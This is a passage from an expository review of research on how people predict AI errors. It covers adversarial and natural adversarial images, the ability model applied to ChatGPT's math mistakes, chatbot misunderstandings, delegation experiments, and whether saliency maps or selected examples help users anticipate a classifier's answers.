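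Firestone accepted that participants had scored at chance on the new static images, but thought the limits of human eyesight might be the reason, rather than any difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is the main explanation for adversarial images in general. One method produced some images that people could match to a label and others that they could not, and some attacks change things anyone can see, such as an object's colour or pose.

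Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtle changes to an image can have some effect on people. But someone whose perception of an elephant shifts very slightly towards a clock will still call it an elephant, and has no reason to predict that a network will label it a clock.

Firestone's modest claim still holds after the critique, because people did better than chance on most of the image sets. The title of an earlier version of the critique, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019), is too strong for the same reason. For someone who wants to predict a classifier's answers, however, how often people agree with it matters more than whether they beat chance, and matching it on five images out of 48 would be little help.

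### Guessing a wrong label and foreseeing an error

Neither side tested whether people can foresee that a classifier will make an error. In the 2019 experiments, the classifier had mislabelled every image, and most participants knew that its answers were surprising. They only had to work out which wrong answer it had given. VentureBeat's *humans can predict how machines misclassify adversarial images* (2019) wrongly reported that the networks had labelled some of the images correctly. In that case, participants would also have had to work out which images were mislabelled.

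For the altered digits, Zhou and Firestone removed the original digit from the options, so a participant who saw a 4 could not answer "4". If that option had been available and she had not known that the machine had made a mistake, she would probably have predicted "4" and been wrong. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* argues that people who know about a mistake stop asking what the picture shows and look instead for something that could have caused it.

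Suppose a person looks at perturbed photographs without being warned and suspects an error in 20% of them. When she suspects one, she picks the network's label over a random alternative 73% of the time, as participants did with the noisy patches. She would then predict the network's answer for only about 15% of the photographs (0.20 × 0.73), and most of her failures would come from not suspecting an error.

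With fooling images, the error itself is easier to foresee. The picture shows no object, so any object label is wrong. A viewer who knows that the classifier has to choose a label can predict an error without a hint, even if she can't tell whether the label will be "bagel" or "pretzel". She may still misjudge the classifier's confidence if she expects it to be as low as her own, because the classifier may report more than 99%.

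A person deciding whether to accept or override a classifier's answer usually only needs to suspect that the answer is wrong. Guessing which wrong label the classifier would give is more useful when the person already has grounds for suspicion and there are few possibilities. Zhou and Firestone give the example of a speed limit sign with odd marks on it. Someone who notices the marks might work out that a self-driving car could read 45 as 75.

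### Predicting errors on unaltered photographs

In *When will AI misclassify?* (2023), Nartker, Zhou and Firestone asked the harder question of whether people can foresee errors no person would make. They used natural adversarial images, which are ordinary, unaltered photographs that consistently fool many different classifiers. One shows a bird that a classifier might call a sundial because of its shadow. Another shows a straw beach umbrella that a classifier might call a broom. Folke, Li and colleagues also used such photographs in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) to test whether explanations help people catch errors.

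In the first of the five experiments, participants accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. In the next three, they also predicted how machines would misclassify the photographs, so they were not just picking out ones that looked unusual. In these four experiments, participants chose between two alternatives. In the fifth, the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, which is closer to how someone would monitor a real system, and participants could still anticipate the errors.

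The researchers suggest that people can sense how easy or hard a photograph is to classify. That would be difficulty projection, and it makes this study better evidence for the habit than the 2019 experiments, in which nobody had to tell errors from correct answers. It also suggests that people can foresee errors that look absurd. No person would call the bird a sundial, but someone might notice that the shadow is prominent and could confuse a machine.

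But natural adversarial images are an extreme group, because many classifiers get them wrong. People may find it harder to predict an error that only one classifier makes. Errors are also rarer in ordinary use than in a test built around them. Suppose a person catches 75% of a classifier's errors and wrongly doubts 25% of its correct answers. She would score 75% on any mix of photographs. But if the classifier is wrong on 40 of 1,000 photographs, she would catch 30 errors and doubt 240 correct answers, so only one in nine of her doubts would be right.

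It is also unclear how far these findings apply to 2026 chatbots that accept images. A chatbot doesn't have to choose from a fixed list of labels, so users can't narrow down its possible wrong answers as participants in these experiments could. They can still judge whether a photograph looks confusing, but that helps only if the photographs that mislead current systems look confusing to people, as the bird and the umbrella seem to have, rather than plain, like the daisy.

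## How people predict the errors of language models

When deciding whether to believe a chatbot's answer, people can consider how hard the question is, much as they might consider whether a photograph looks confusing. They have usually also seen the chatbot answer other questions, and can use those answers as evidence. Someone who has just seen it get a simple sum wrong, for example, may doubt what it says about tax law. Much of the research on language models is about how people use one answer to predict whether another will be right.

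### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux explain the step with their ability model, which draws on item response theory, the method that Kelly and colleagues used in their trivia experiment. In the model, a person sums up how good an agent is at a subject, such as mathematics, in a single number called its ability. The person expects a more able agent to do at least as well as a less able one on every task, and expects every agent to do worse as the tasks get harder.

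In this model, how much an answer shows about an agent's ability depends on the difficulty of the task. Success at a hard task is a strong sign of high ability because weak agents rarely succeed at hard tasks, and failure at an easy task is a strong sign of low ability because strong agents rarely fail at easy ones.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a person thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent passes 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak agent passes 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. The person then sees the agent fail an easy task. Strong agents do this 5% of the time and weak ones 30% of the time, so the chance that this agent is strong falls from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%.

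| What she sees | Chance that the agent is strong | Chance that it passes another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Success on an easy task | 58% | 43% |
| Success on a hard task | 75% | 50% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| Failure on an easy task | 14% | 26% |

The last column is the average of strong and weak agents' success rates on hard tasks, weighted by how likely she now thinks the agent is to be each kind. After seeing the agent fail one easy task, she expects it to do worse on hard tasks than if she had seen it fail one hard task.

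This is sensible reasoning about pupils. To apply it to an AI, a person needs to know which tasks are hard for the AI, and usually she knows only which are hard for people. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that she mixes the two:

*assumed difficulty* = λ × *human difficulty* + (1 − λ) × *AI difficulty*

Her degree of projection is a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, she judges how hard a task is for the AI entirely by how hard it is for people.

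Suppose λ is 1, but how hard people find a task doesn't affect whether the AI fails it. A strong AI passes 80% of all tasks, easy or hard, and a weak one passes 50%. After a failure on any task, the chance that the AI is strong should fall to 29%, and after a success it should rise to 62%. If she uses the figures in the table instead, she reacts too strongly to failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones, and slightly too weakly to the other results.

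### Predicting ChatGPT's mistakes in mathematics

To test whether people reason like this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. Adults recruited online gave about 42 answers per problem and got 67% right on average. ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) got 82% right. Its success was uncorrelated with how hard people found a problem, and it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everyone could solve.

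In the main experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's answers and 222 others predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant solved ten problems and, after each one, gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the other person had answered it correctly. They earned a small bonus for accuracy.

On average, participants predicted that ChatGPT had an 80% chance of solving a problem, which was very close to its actual accuracy. But they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, giving it about a 90% chance on the easiest and 65% on the hardest. For each extra percentage point of difficulty for humans, predictions fell by about 0.32 points for ChatGPT and 0.65 points for a person.

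The slope for ChatGPT was only half as steep as for other people, which might mean that participants only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT. But they may also have thought that ChatGPT was better at mathematics, and a very good mathematician's accuracy drops less on hard problems. To check this, Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. Their predictions for other people fell by 0.35 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT. At least some of the gap therefore seems to reflect a higher opinion of ChatGPT's ability.

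The experiment may exaggerate how much people project in ordinary use, because participants had just tried each problem themselves. People who ask a chatbot to solve a problem often haven't tried it first, so they have to guess how hard it is. Despite the slope, participants may still have expected ChatGPT to solve the hard problems. Their average estimate was 65% even on the hardest ones, so if they had to answer yes or no, many might have predicted success on every problem and scored the same as the baseline that always predicts a correct answer.

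How difficult people find a question does correlate with language models' errors in some studies, including Zhou and colleagues'. *SciPredict* (2026) also reports that human ratings of difficulty correlated with how accurately models predicted the results of scientific experiments. Even where such a correlation exists, people may lower their predictions of a model's accuracy too much or too little for harder questions.

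### What one answer does to the next prediction

Participants then made one more prediction, for a problem that most people fail. They could revise it after seeing ChatGPT's result on a different problem, which was either very easy or very hard for people. Some saw ChatGPT succeed and others saw it fail.

Their revisions followed the ability model. According to the published estimates, a success on a problem that 87% of people fail raised the prediction by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one that 7% fail. A failure on an easy problem lowered the prediction by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

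The effect of difficulty was smaller after failures than after successes, but it is better evidence that people were reasoning about ChatGPT's ability. Every participant was predicting a hard problem, so someone who saw ChatGPT solve another hard problem could have expected success because the problems were similar, without thinking about ability. Reasoning from similarity would also make a failure on a hard problem lower predictions more than a failure on an easy one, but the easy failure lowered them more. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may consider both ability and similarity, which would explain why difficulty mattered less after failures.

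### Handing over easy and hard tasks

Someone who predicts an AI's performance entirely from how hard tasks are for humans tends to use the AI for everything or for nothing. Suppose a manager gives an AI only the hard problems, and it does better on them than her staff. She concludes that it has more ability than they do and expects it to beat them on the easy problems too. If it does worse than her staff, she concludes that it has less ability and stops using it. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who reasons this way never settles on using the AI for just one kind of task, even when that would be best. She can settle on not using it at all, because she then sees no new results that could change her mind.

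They tested this with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, and the AI solved 66% of both. Participants practiced on 60 problems, half from each set. They gave each problem to either the AI or a randomly chosen person, then saw whether the one they chose had solved it. At the end, they decided who would solve ten more problems from each set. The table shows the average number of correct answers each decision would produce.

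| Decision | Easy problems (of 10) | Hard problems (of 10) | Total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for the hard problems only | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI for the easy problems only | 6.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

Dreyfuss and Raux also varied how human the AI seemed. One group worked with "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and whose sample answers appeared on screen as if someone were typing them. The other group worked with the same AI, but it was called "black box" and the instructions avoided any reference to a human being. The researchers expected the "black box" framing to weaken projection and thereby reduce the tendency to use the AI for everything.

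| Final decision | "Morgan" (59 people) | "Black box" (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI for the hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

These figures come from the second and smaller of two samples. In the first, with 309 people, the black-box framing also made participants less likely to use the AI for everything, but it didn't make them more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that many of these participants had misjudged which set people found harder, so for the second sample they described the sets as "grade school" and "high school" problems. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the first results, and the improvement in the second sample only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). The evidence that a human-like presentation leads people to overuse an AI is stronger than the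 evidence that removing it leads them to use the AI well.

The black-box framing also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which alone could have made them more reluctant to use it for everything. But the difference between the groups barely changed when the researchers adjusted for these expectations. Participants in the Morgan group also gave more closely related estimates of the AI's success on easy and hard problems, as people would if they were judging a single underlying ability.

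Some participants who used the AI for everything may not have projected difficulty. Suppose a participant gave 15 of the easy practice problems to the AI and 15 to people. On average, she would see 9.9 successes from the AI and 11.7 from people. With so few problems, the AI would do at least as well as people about 30% of the time by chance, in which case she could reasonably have chosen it for the easy problems too. This mistake also lost participants an average of only 1.2 correct answers out of 20.

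Dreyfuss and Raux extend their theory to an AI that improves over time. A person who projects human difficulty onto it starts using it too late, because its failures on easy tasks make it look worse than it is. Once it seems better than people overall, she uses it for everything, including tasks that people still do better.

### Reactions to strange misunderstandings

People can project more than difficulty onto AI. Dreyfuss and Raux also studied whether people expect a chatbot to confuse the questions that a person might confuse. They used Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the closest match to a parent's question in a list of prepared questions and shows the answer to that one instead of writing a new answer. People at the website have checked the prepared answers, so when Dewey fails, it usually gives good advice about something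 else.

Some of these failures are easier to understand than others. In one of the researchers' examples, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where in the car to install the seat doesn't help, but a person who misheard the question might give it. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally unhelpful and much stranger.

The experiment's 905 participants were parents or were expecting or planning to have a child. They all saw the same three conversations in which Dewey gave a useful answer, then two in which it misunderstood. One group saw misunderstandings that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable for a person, and the other group saw unreasonable ones. The researchers had matched the two kinds of misunderstanding so that parents rated the answers as equally useless.

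Participants' estimates of how often Dewey would answer correctly fell in both groups, but the drop was 80% larger after the unreasonable misunderstandings, and the drop in trust was 75% larger. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. In the group that had seen reasonable misunderstandings, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% in the other group. Over the next three weeks, only 3.3% of the first group (roughly 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (roughly 6) asked it a question.

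Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so at least one of them misjudged it on average. But it may have been reasonable for participants to draw conclusions from a strange misunderstanding. They knew little about Dewey, and a chatbot that answers a question about car seats with advice on baby food could well be worse than one that stays on topic. The researchers reply that Dewey was highly accurate overall and that its measure of similarity simply differs from a person's. That is true, but a parent using Dewey for the first time couldn't know it.

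Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error, since a newcomer has little other information. A user who stopped projecting could learn about each task separately, but she would need to see many more answers and might give up on a useful tool before seeing enough.

Developers could also try to change the errors themselves. In an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux suggested that training should account for how much each mistake damages people's trust, as well as the number of mistakes. If people now underrate a chatbot, this could bring their trust closer to the chatbot's accuracy. It might also make the remaining errors harder to catch, like the sensible-sounding wrong answers in Zhou and colleagues' study.

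### The human generalization function

While Dreyfuss and Raux studied how people generalise within mathematics, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, looked at a much wider range of questions. They introduced the human generalization function, which describes how a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly changes after she sees its answer to another. She starts with a probability *b*(*x*) that the model will answer question *x* correctly, and revises it to *b*(*x* | *x′*) after seeing its answer to question *x′*. For example, she might give the model a 60% chance of solving a physics problem, then raise that to 75% after watching it solve an algebra problem.

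The researchers collected 18,972 examples of such beliefs from an online survey. The questions came from 79 sets used to test language models and covered subjects from law and medicine to logic puzzles. Participants weren't told which model had given the answers.

For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change what people believed about the other. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. To find pairs that did change people's beliefs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the responses collected so far and used it to choose most of the later pairs.

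BERT's estimates suggest that wrong answers affect people's beliefs more than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, the average estimated probability that an answer would change someone's belief was 46% for a wrong answer and 32% for a right one. Difficulty also seems to matter. In one pair, a right answer to a basic question about colours was unlikely to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was much more likely to. The ability model predicts the same pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux think it can also explain why most pairs had no effect, if people see ability in mathematics as related to ability in physics but not to ability in literature.

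Vafa and colleagues also found that people generalise in fairly consistent ways. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT identified the pair that had changed them 81% of the time. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was correct scored 60%, and GPT-4, given ten examples, scored 64%. The test may have favoured BERT, however, because the researchers had drawn the pairs from those that BERT rated most and least likely to change beliefs.

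### How a better model can lead to worse results

A model that answers more questions correctly can still be less useful if people misjudge which questions to give it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

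Suppose a user has 100 arithmetic questions and 100 questions in multivariable calculus. She tries model A, sees that it can only do arithmetic, and gives it only the arithmetic questions. She then sees model B solve a calculus problem, assumes that it can also do arithmetic, and gives it all 200 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer (of 300) | 100 | 200 |
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
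| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Share of answers that are right | 100% | 67% |

Switching from model A to model B gives her 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones, so she is worse off only if a wrong answer loses more than a right one earns. In Bansal and colleagues' game, a right answer earned 4 cents and a wrong one lost 16. With those payoffs, she would earn 400 cents with model A and lose 800 with model B. If she knew about the gap in model B's abilities, she would earn 800 cents.

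In one real case from the survey, people became more confident that Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, could solve a basic arithmetic problem after they saw it correctly answer an economics question about saving and spending. It got the arithmetic problem wrong. The researchers chose cases like this one as illustrations, so they don't show how often people are misled in this way.

To compare eight models more systematically, Vafa and colleagues used a score that rewards confidence in a model's right answers and doubt about its wrong ones. For a single answer, the score is

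*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *b* is the user's belief that the answer is right, and α is how much more wrong answers count. They averaged this over 500 pairs of questions and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. An α of 1 represents someone willing to use a model when she is more than 50% sure of its answer, and an α of 99 represents someone who needs to be 99% sure.

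At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models (0.569) and Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, had the lowest (0.466). At the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored lower than Alpaca (0.379 versus 0.392). The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

These scores only weakly support that conclusion. The beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think, and the eight models' scores at the 99% threshold are all within 0.013 of one another. The measure can also give a better model a lower score when users haven't overestimated it. If a user knows each model's overall accuracy but can't tell which answers are wrong, she is equally confident in every answer a given model gives. At the 99% threshold, she would score 0.31 with a model that is right 70% of the time and 0.60 with one that is right 40% of the time.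 The better model scores lower because she trusts it more, including when it is wrong. So a ranking like the one Vafa and colleagues found could arise even among people who judge every model's overall accuracy correctly.

### Errors on easy tasks and what people will pay

The 2024 papers tested models that are now several generations old. Current models would probably solve nearly all of the school problems that ChatGPT 3.5 attempted, so people who expected failures on the hard problems would now be too pessimistic about them and no longer too optimistic about the easy ones. How people reason from one answer to another may have changed less than the models. Two experiments from 2026 studied this reasoning with errors that the researchers controlled, so their results don't depend on the weaknesses of any particular model.

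In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people in the United States watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for three of the six groups and on the most complex for the other three. The researchers had predicted in their preregistration, partly because of Dreyfuss and Raux's findings, that people would value the tool less after it failed on simple diagrams.

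Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each one it produced correctly. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

More errors led to lower bids, with averages of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid an average of 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But errors on simple diagrams lowered people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them significantly more than errors on complex ones did. In an unplanned analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than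 after five on complex ones.

The researchers suggest that people may not mind an AI that fails in unhuman ways, as long as they can see where it fails. Calculators are unlike people, but people know what calculators can do and use them without hesitation. Errors on the simplest diagrams formed a pattern as easy to see as the one formed by errors on the most complex diagrams. The researchers also note that beliefs about a tool can change without affecting what people will pay for it, which could partly reconcile their results with those of Dreyfuss and Raux.

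The ability model may explain even more of the difference. Dreyfuss and Raux showed each person only one answer, while everyone in the diagram experiment saw all ten. Those who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones, which is strong evidence of high ability. In the earlier example, one failure on an easy task lowers the chance that an agent is strong to 14%, and one failure on a hard task lowers it to 33%. If the person also sees a success on the other kind of task, the chances become 33% and 40%, so the gap shrinks from 19 points to 7. In the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, the gap disappears completely, because only the number of right answers matters when everyone takes the same test. Participants who fully projected difficulty could therefore have bid almost the same in both conditions.

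Average bids can also hide what people learned. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, while someone who saw it fail on complex diagrams might do the reverse. If these changes cancelled out, both people would have the same average bid. Comparing bids for simple and complex diagrams separately would better test whether people expected the errors to recur on the same kind of diagram.

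### Carrying beliefs from one kind of task to another

The other 2026 experiment, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied what happens when people use the same AI for unrelated tasks. The simulated AI's accuracy varied across the three tasks (grammar, travel and pictures). When the 240 participants started a new task, their opinion of the AI from the previous task partly carried over. Participants who estimated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task estimated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

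This seems to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which most answers had no effect on beliefs about unrelated questions. But people in the survey saw only one answer before revising their beliefs, while those in the 2026 experiment had worked with the AI through a series of trials. One right answer about grammar may not change how well someone expects the AI to answer questions about travel, but a long run of right answers could make them think that the AI is good in general.

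It is reasonable for users to carry over some trust from one task to the next, as it was in the trivia experiment, so the researchers were too strict in expecting a rational user to start afresh each time. Carry-over becomes a problem when an AI is much better at one task than another. For example, a user impressed by its grammar may begin by trusting its travel plans too much.

Within each task, participants were also slow to correct their estimates, changing them in the right direction but by only about half as much as the evidence justified. If a run of bad travel advice should have lowered someone's estimate from 80% to 60%, the estimate would typically have fallen to about 70%. The bids in the diagram experiment may reflect similar caution. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after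 five, yet average bids fell by only 6 cents. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own skill.

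## Whether explanations and examples improve predictions

People are slow to correct what they believe about an AI, partly because they usually see only its answers. Researchers have tried to help by giving people more information, such as which parts of a picture influenced a classifier or a written warning about where it fails. If this works, people should rely less on the assumption that the AI sees or thinks as they do, and catch more of its errors.

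### Similar pictures in the baseball experiment

In their baseball experiment, Glasgow and colleagues tested whether seeing similar pictures helped participants. In the second and third blocks of 20 pictures, some of the 149 participants saw each picture with its four nearest neighbours, the pictures in the collection with the most similar features. The control group saw only the picture.

The features were 4,096 numbers that the classifier computed for each picture, using a neural network trained on ImageNet. A second program in the classifier used those numbers to decide whether the picture was about baseball. To find the neighbours, the researchers reduced each list to two numbers, plotted all 9,023 pictures on a flat map, and took the four closest to the target. Pictures with similar features often get the same label, so if a photograph of a soccer match has four baseball photographs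 as neighbours, the classifier may well label it "baseball".

| Correct predictions (of 20) | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Group that saw neighbours in blocks 2 and 3 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always predicting that the classifier is right | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The neighbours significantly improved predictions, by half a picture in the second block and 1.5 pictures in the third. But only the third-block average beat the baseline of always predicting that the AI is correct, by just 0.3 of a picture.

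The control group would have averaged about 13.8 by relying purely on belief projection, that is, by always predicting that the classifier would agree with them, since about 98% of their own labels were correct. Instead they tried to work out where the classifier would differ from them, which lowered their average to 12.0. That average means two more false alarms than hits, the same score they would have got by predicting errors on five pictures chosen at random.

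Some participants may still have noticed which pictures the classifier was likely to get wrong. They commented most often on pictures that it mislabeled as "baseball", and they wrote these comments before they saw its answer. One of the better performers decided that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more to the classifier than bats and gloves.

People who saw neighbours predicted the classifier's answers better when more of the neighbours matched those answers. The researchers deliberately chose pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other class. In a more ordinary collection, the neighbours might usually match what a person already sees, and so give little warning of an error.

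The neighbours also made people worse at labelling the pictures themselves. Their own labels were 98.9% correct in the first block, but 92.4% and 93.4% in the two blocks with neighbours. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people may "mechanomorphize" themselves, or start to see pictures more as the machine does.

If so, the improvement in predictions may be less useful than it looks. In the third block, this group mislabelled about 1.3 of the 20 pictures on average. If the classifier had also mislabelled all of those, people who predicted that it would choose the same labels they did would have scored about 15.3, more than the group's average. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from people making the same mistakes as the classifier, which wouldn't help anyone whose job was to catch those mistakes.

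### Saliency maps

Two of the displays that failed to help people predict Vicki's answers were saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. One way to make such a map is to work backwards from the network's output through its layers, estimating how much each pixel contributed to the answer. If the map for the label "train" highlights the rails, a user might suspect that the network will also answer "train" for other pictures with rail-like lines.

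Folke and colleagues had more success using saliency maps with an image classifier. Their 160 participants predicted which of two labels ResNet-50 had given to each of 89 pictures. ResNet-50 had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Of the errors, 30 were on natural adversarial images, the unaltered photographs that fool many classifiers, and 29 were on more ordinary photographs.

One group of 40 participants saw only the picture. The other three groups also saw a saliency map, four example pictures, or both. The researchers chose the examples, two for each label, with a method called Bayesian teaching. It uses a simplified version of the network as a stand-in for a human learner and searches for examples that would lead this stand-in to assign at least 80% probability to the network's label.

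The table shows how likely a typical participant was to predict the network's answer, calculated from the published statistical model.

| Help shown | Errors on natural adversarial images | Errors on ordinary photographs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Saliency map | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Both | 47% | 39% | 88% |

Without help, people predicted nearly all the correct answers but about a quarter of the errors, as expected if they assumed that the network would agree with them. Maps and examples each helped them predict errors, but using both worked no better than using maps alone. Folke and colleagues say that, on adversarial images, maps improved predictions about four times as much as examples did, though their own estimates suggest a little over twice as much.

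Maps and examples also made people doubt some correct answers. For ordinary photographs, these estimates imply that maps increase the total number of correct predictions only if the network gets more than about 14% of pictures wrong, and that examples do so only if it gets about two thirds wrong. Maps could still be worthwhile for a more accurate network if missing an error were much worse than doubting a correct answer.

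*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) studied whether people could use saliency maps to predict a network's answers to new pictures. In the experiment, 64 people with technical backgrounds predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar pictures with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12 pictures, but nobody saw a map for the new picture.

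People who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.045). The network was wrong on eight of the 14 pictures, so someone who always predicted an error would have been correct 57.1% of the time. Participants predicted that the network would be right 67.3% of the time, but it was right only 42.9% of the time.

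The maps did change what people paid attention to. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, made up 84% of the features mentioned by people who saw maps and 55% of those mentioned by people who didn't. But the maps couldn't mark properties of the whole picture, such as brightness or contrast, and they showed very little when the network had failed to detect an animal. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may even distract people from causes of error that can't be highlighted.

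### How people read a saliency map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people interpret a saliency map by comparing it with the explanation they would have given. In their account, people start by expecting the classifier to choose the same label they would. If the map highlights the parts of the picture they would have used to explain that label, they become more confident that the classifier will choose it. If it highlights parts that would better explain another label, they start to expect that label instead.

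The researchers write this as an application of Bayes' rule, where *x* is the picture, *e* is the map and *c* is a possible label:

*P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) ∝ *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) × *P*(*c* | *x*)

The last term is how likely the person thought the label was before she saw the map. The middle term is how well the map fits the label, and it depends on the similarity *s* between the map and the one she would have drawn:

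*p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) = λ exp(−λ(1 − *s*))

The number λ determines how strongly a mismatch counts against a label. In one of the researchers' pictures, participants leaned towards "toaster", but the network answered "quill". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gives "toaster" an 80% chance and "quill" 20%. The map's similarity to her own map is 0.3 for "toaster" and 0.7 for "quill", and λ is 5. The map then fits "quill" about 7.4 times better, and the chance she gives "quill" rises to 65%.

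To test the theory, Yang, Folke and Shafto had 41 people predict the network's labels without maps and 46 predict them with maps, using the same 89 pictures as the earlier experiment. Other participants circled the parts of each picture they thought were important for each of the two labels.

In 73% of their predictions without maps, people expected the network to give the correct label. Maps improved their predictions of the network's errors by about 14 percentage points but made their predictions of its correct answers slightly worse. The quality of the maps varied a lot, and for 33 of the 89 pictures, people did worse with the map than without it.

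The theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers (ρ = 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match in rank order). This figure somewhat overstates the theory's success, because one of its inputs is the answers people gave without maps, and some pictures are easier than others with or without a map. But the theory predicted people's answers significantly better than its inputs did alone, which suggests that the comparison with their own explanation affects their answers.

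If the theory is right, people shown a saliency map still project their own idea of what matters in a picture, but they compare it with the map and suspect an error when the two don't match. This helps when the network has relied on something strange and got the answer wrong, but it misleads them when the network has got the answer right that way, as it might by recognising a kimono partly from the wearer's hands. They also get no warning when the network relies on the parts of the picture they would have chosen themselves and still gets the answer wrong.

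### Teaching with selected examples

Another approach is to teach people about an AI with examples before they use it. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a method for choosing the examples. It assumes that a person facing a new question looks for similar ones from her training and follows what she learned from them. If she remembers none, she goes by her initial sense of when to rely on the AI. An algorithm chooses the examples one at a time, always adding the one that should most improve such a person's decisions.

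The researchers tested this with 150 crowdworkers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. They could write their own answer or press a button to let a simulated AI answer for them. The AI was always right on some topics, such as soccer or music, and always wrong on others.

One group of 50 people trained on nine selected examples. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting cases, and wrote down a lesson about when to rely on the AI. A second group trained on examples selected by an older method, without the contrasting cases. A third group had no training but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Everyone then answered 15 test questions, seven of which the AI got right. The scores below measure how closely the wording of an answer matches the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

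| Group | All questions | Questions people answered themselves | Questions they gave to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training method | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Older training method | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No training, but AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

People who trained with the new method did about as well overall as people who could see the AI's answers. They were better at choosing which questions to keep, but not at choosing which to hand over. The AI alone would have scored 46.7, so people who handed over questions at random would have averaged about 46.7 on those questions. The trained group scored only 50.7. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people who could see the AI's answer may have handed over questions when they already agreed with it, to save typing, which would have raised their score on those questions.

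Only 25 of the 50 people in the first group worked out accurate lessons, such as that the AI was good at a particular topic. They scored 62.8 overall, while the others scored 53.5. The lessons may have caused this difference, but the people who learned them may also have been more careful readers who would have scored higher anyway.

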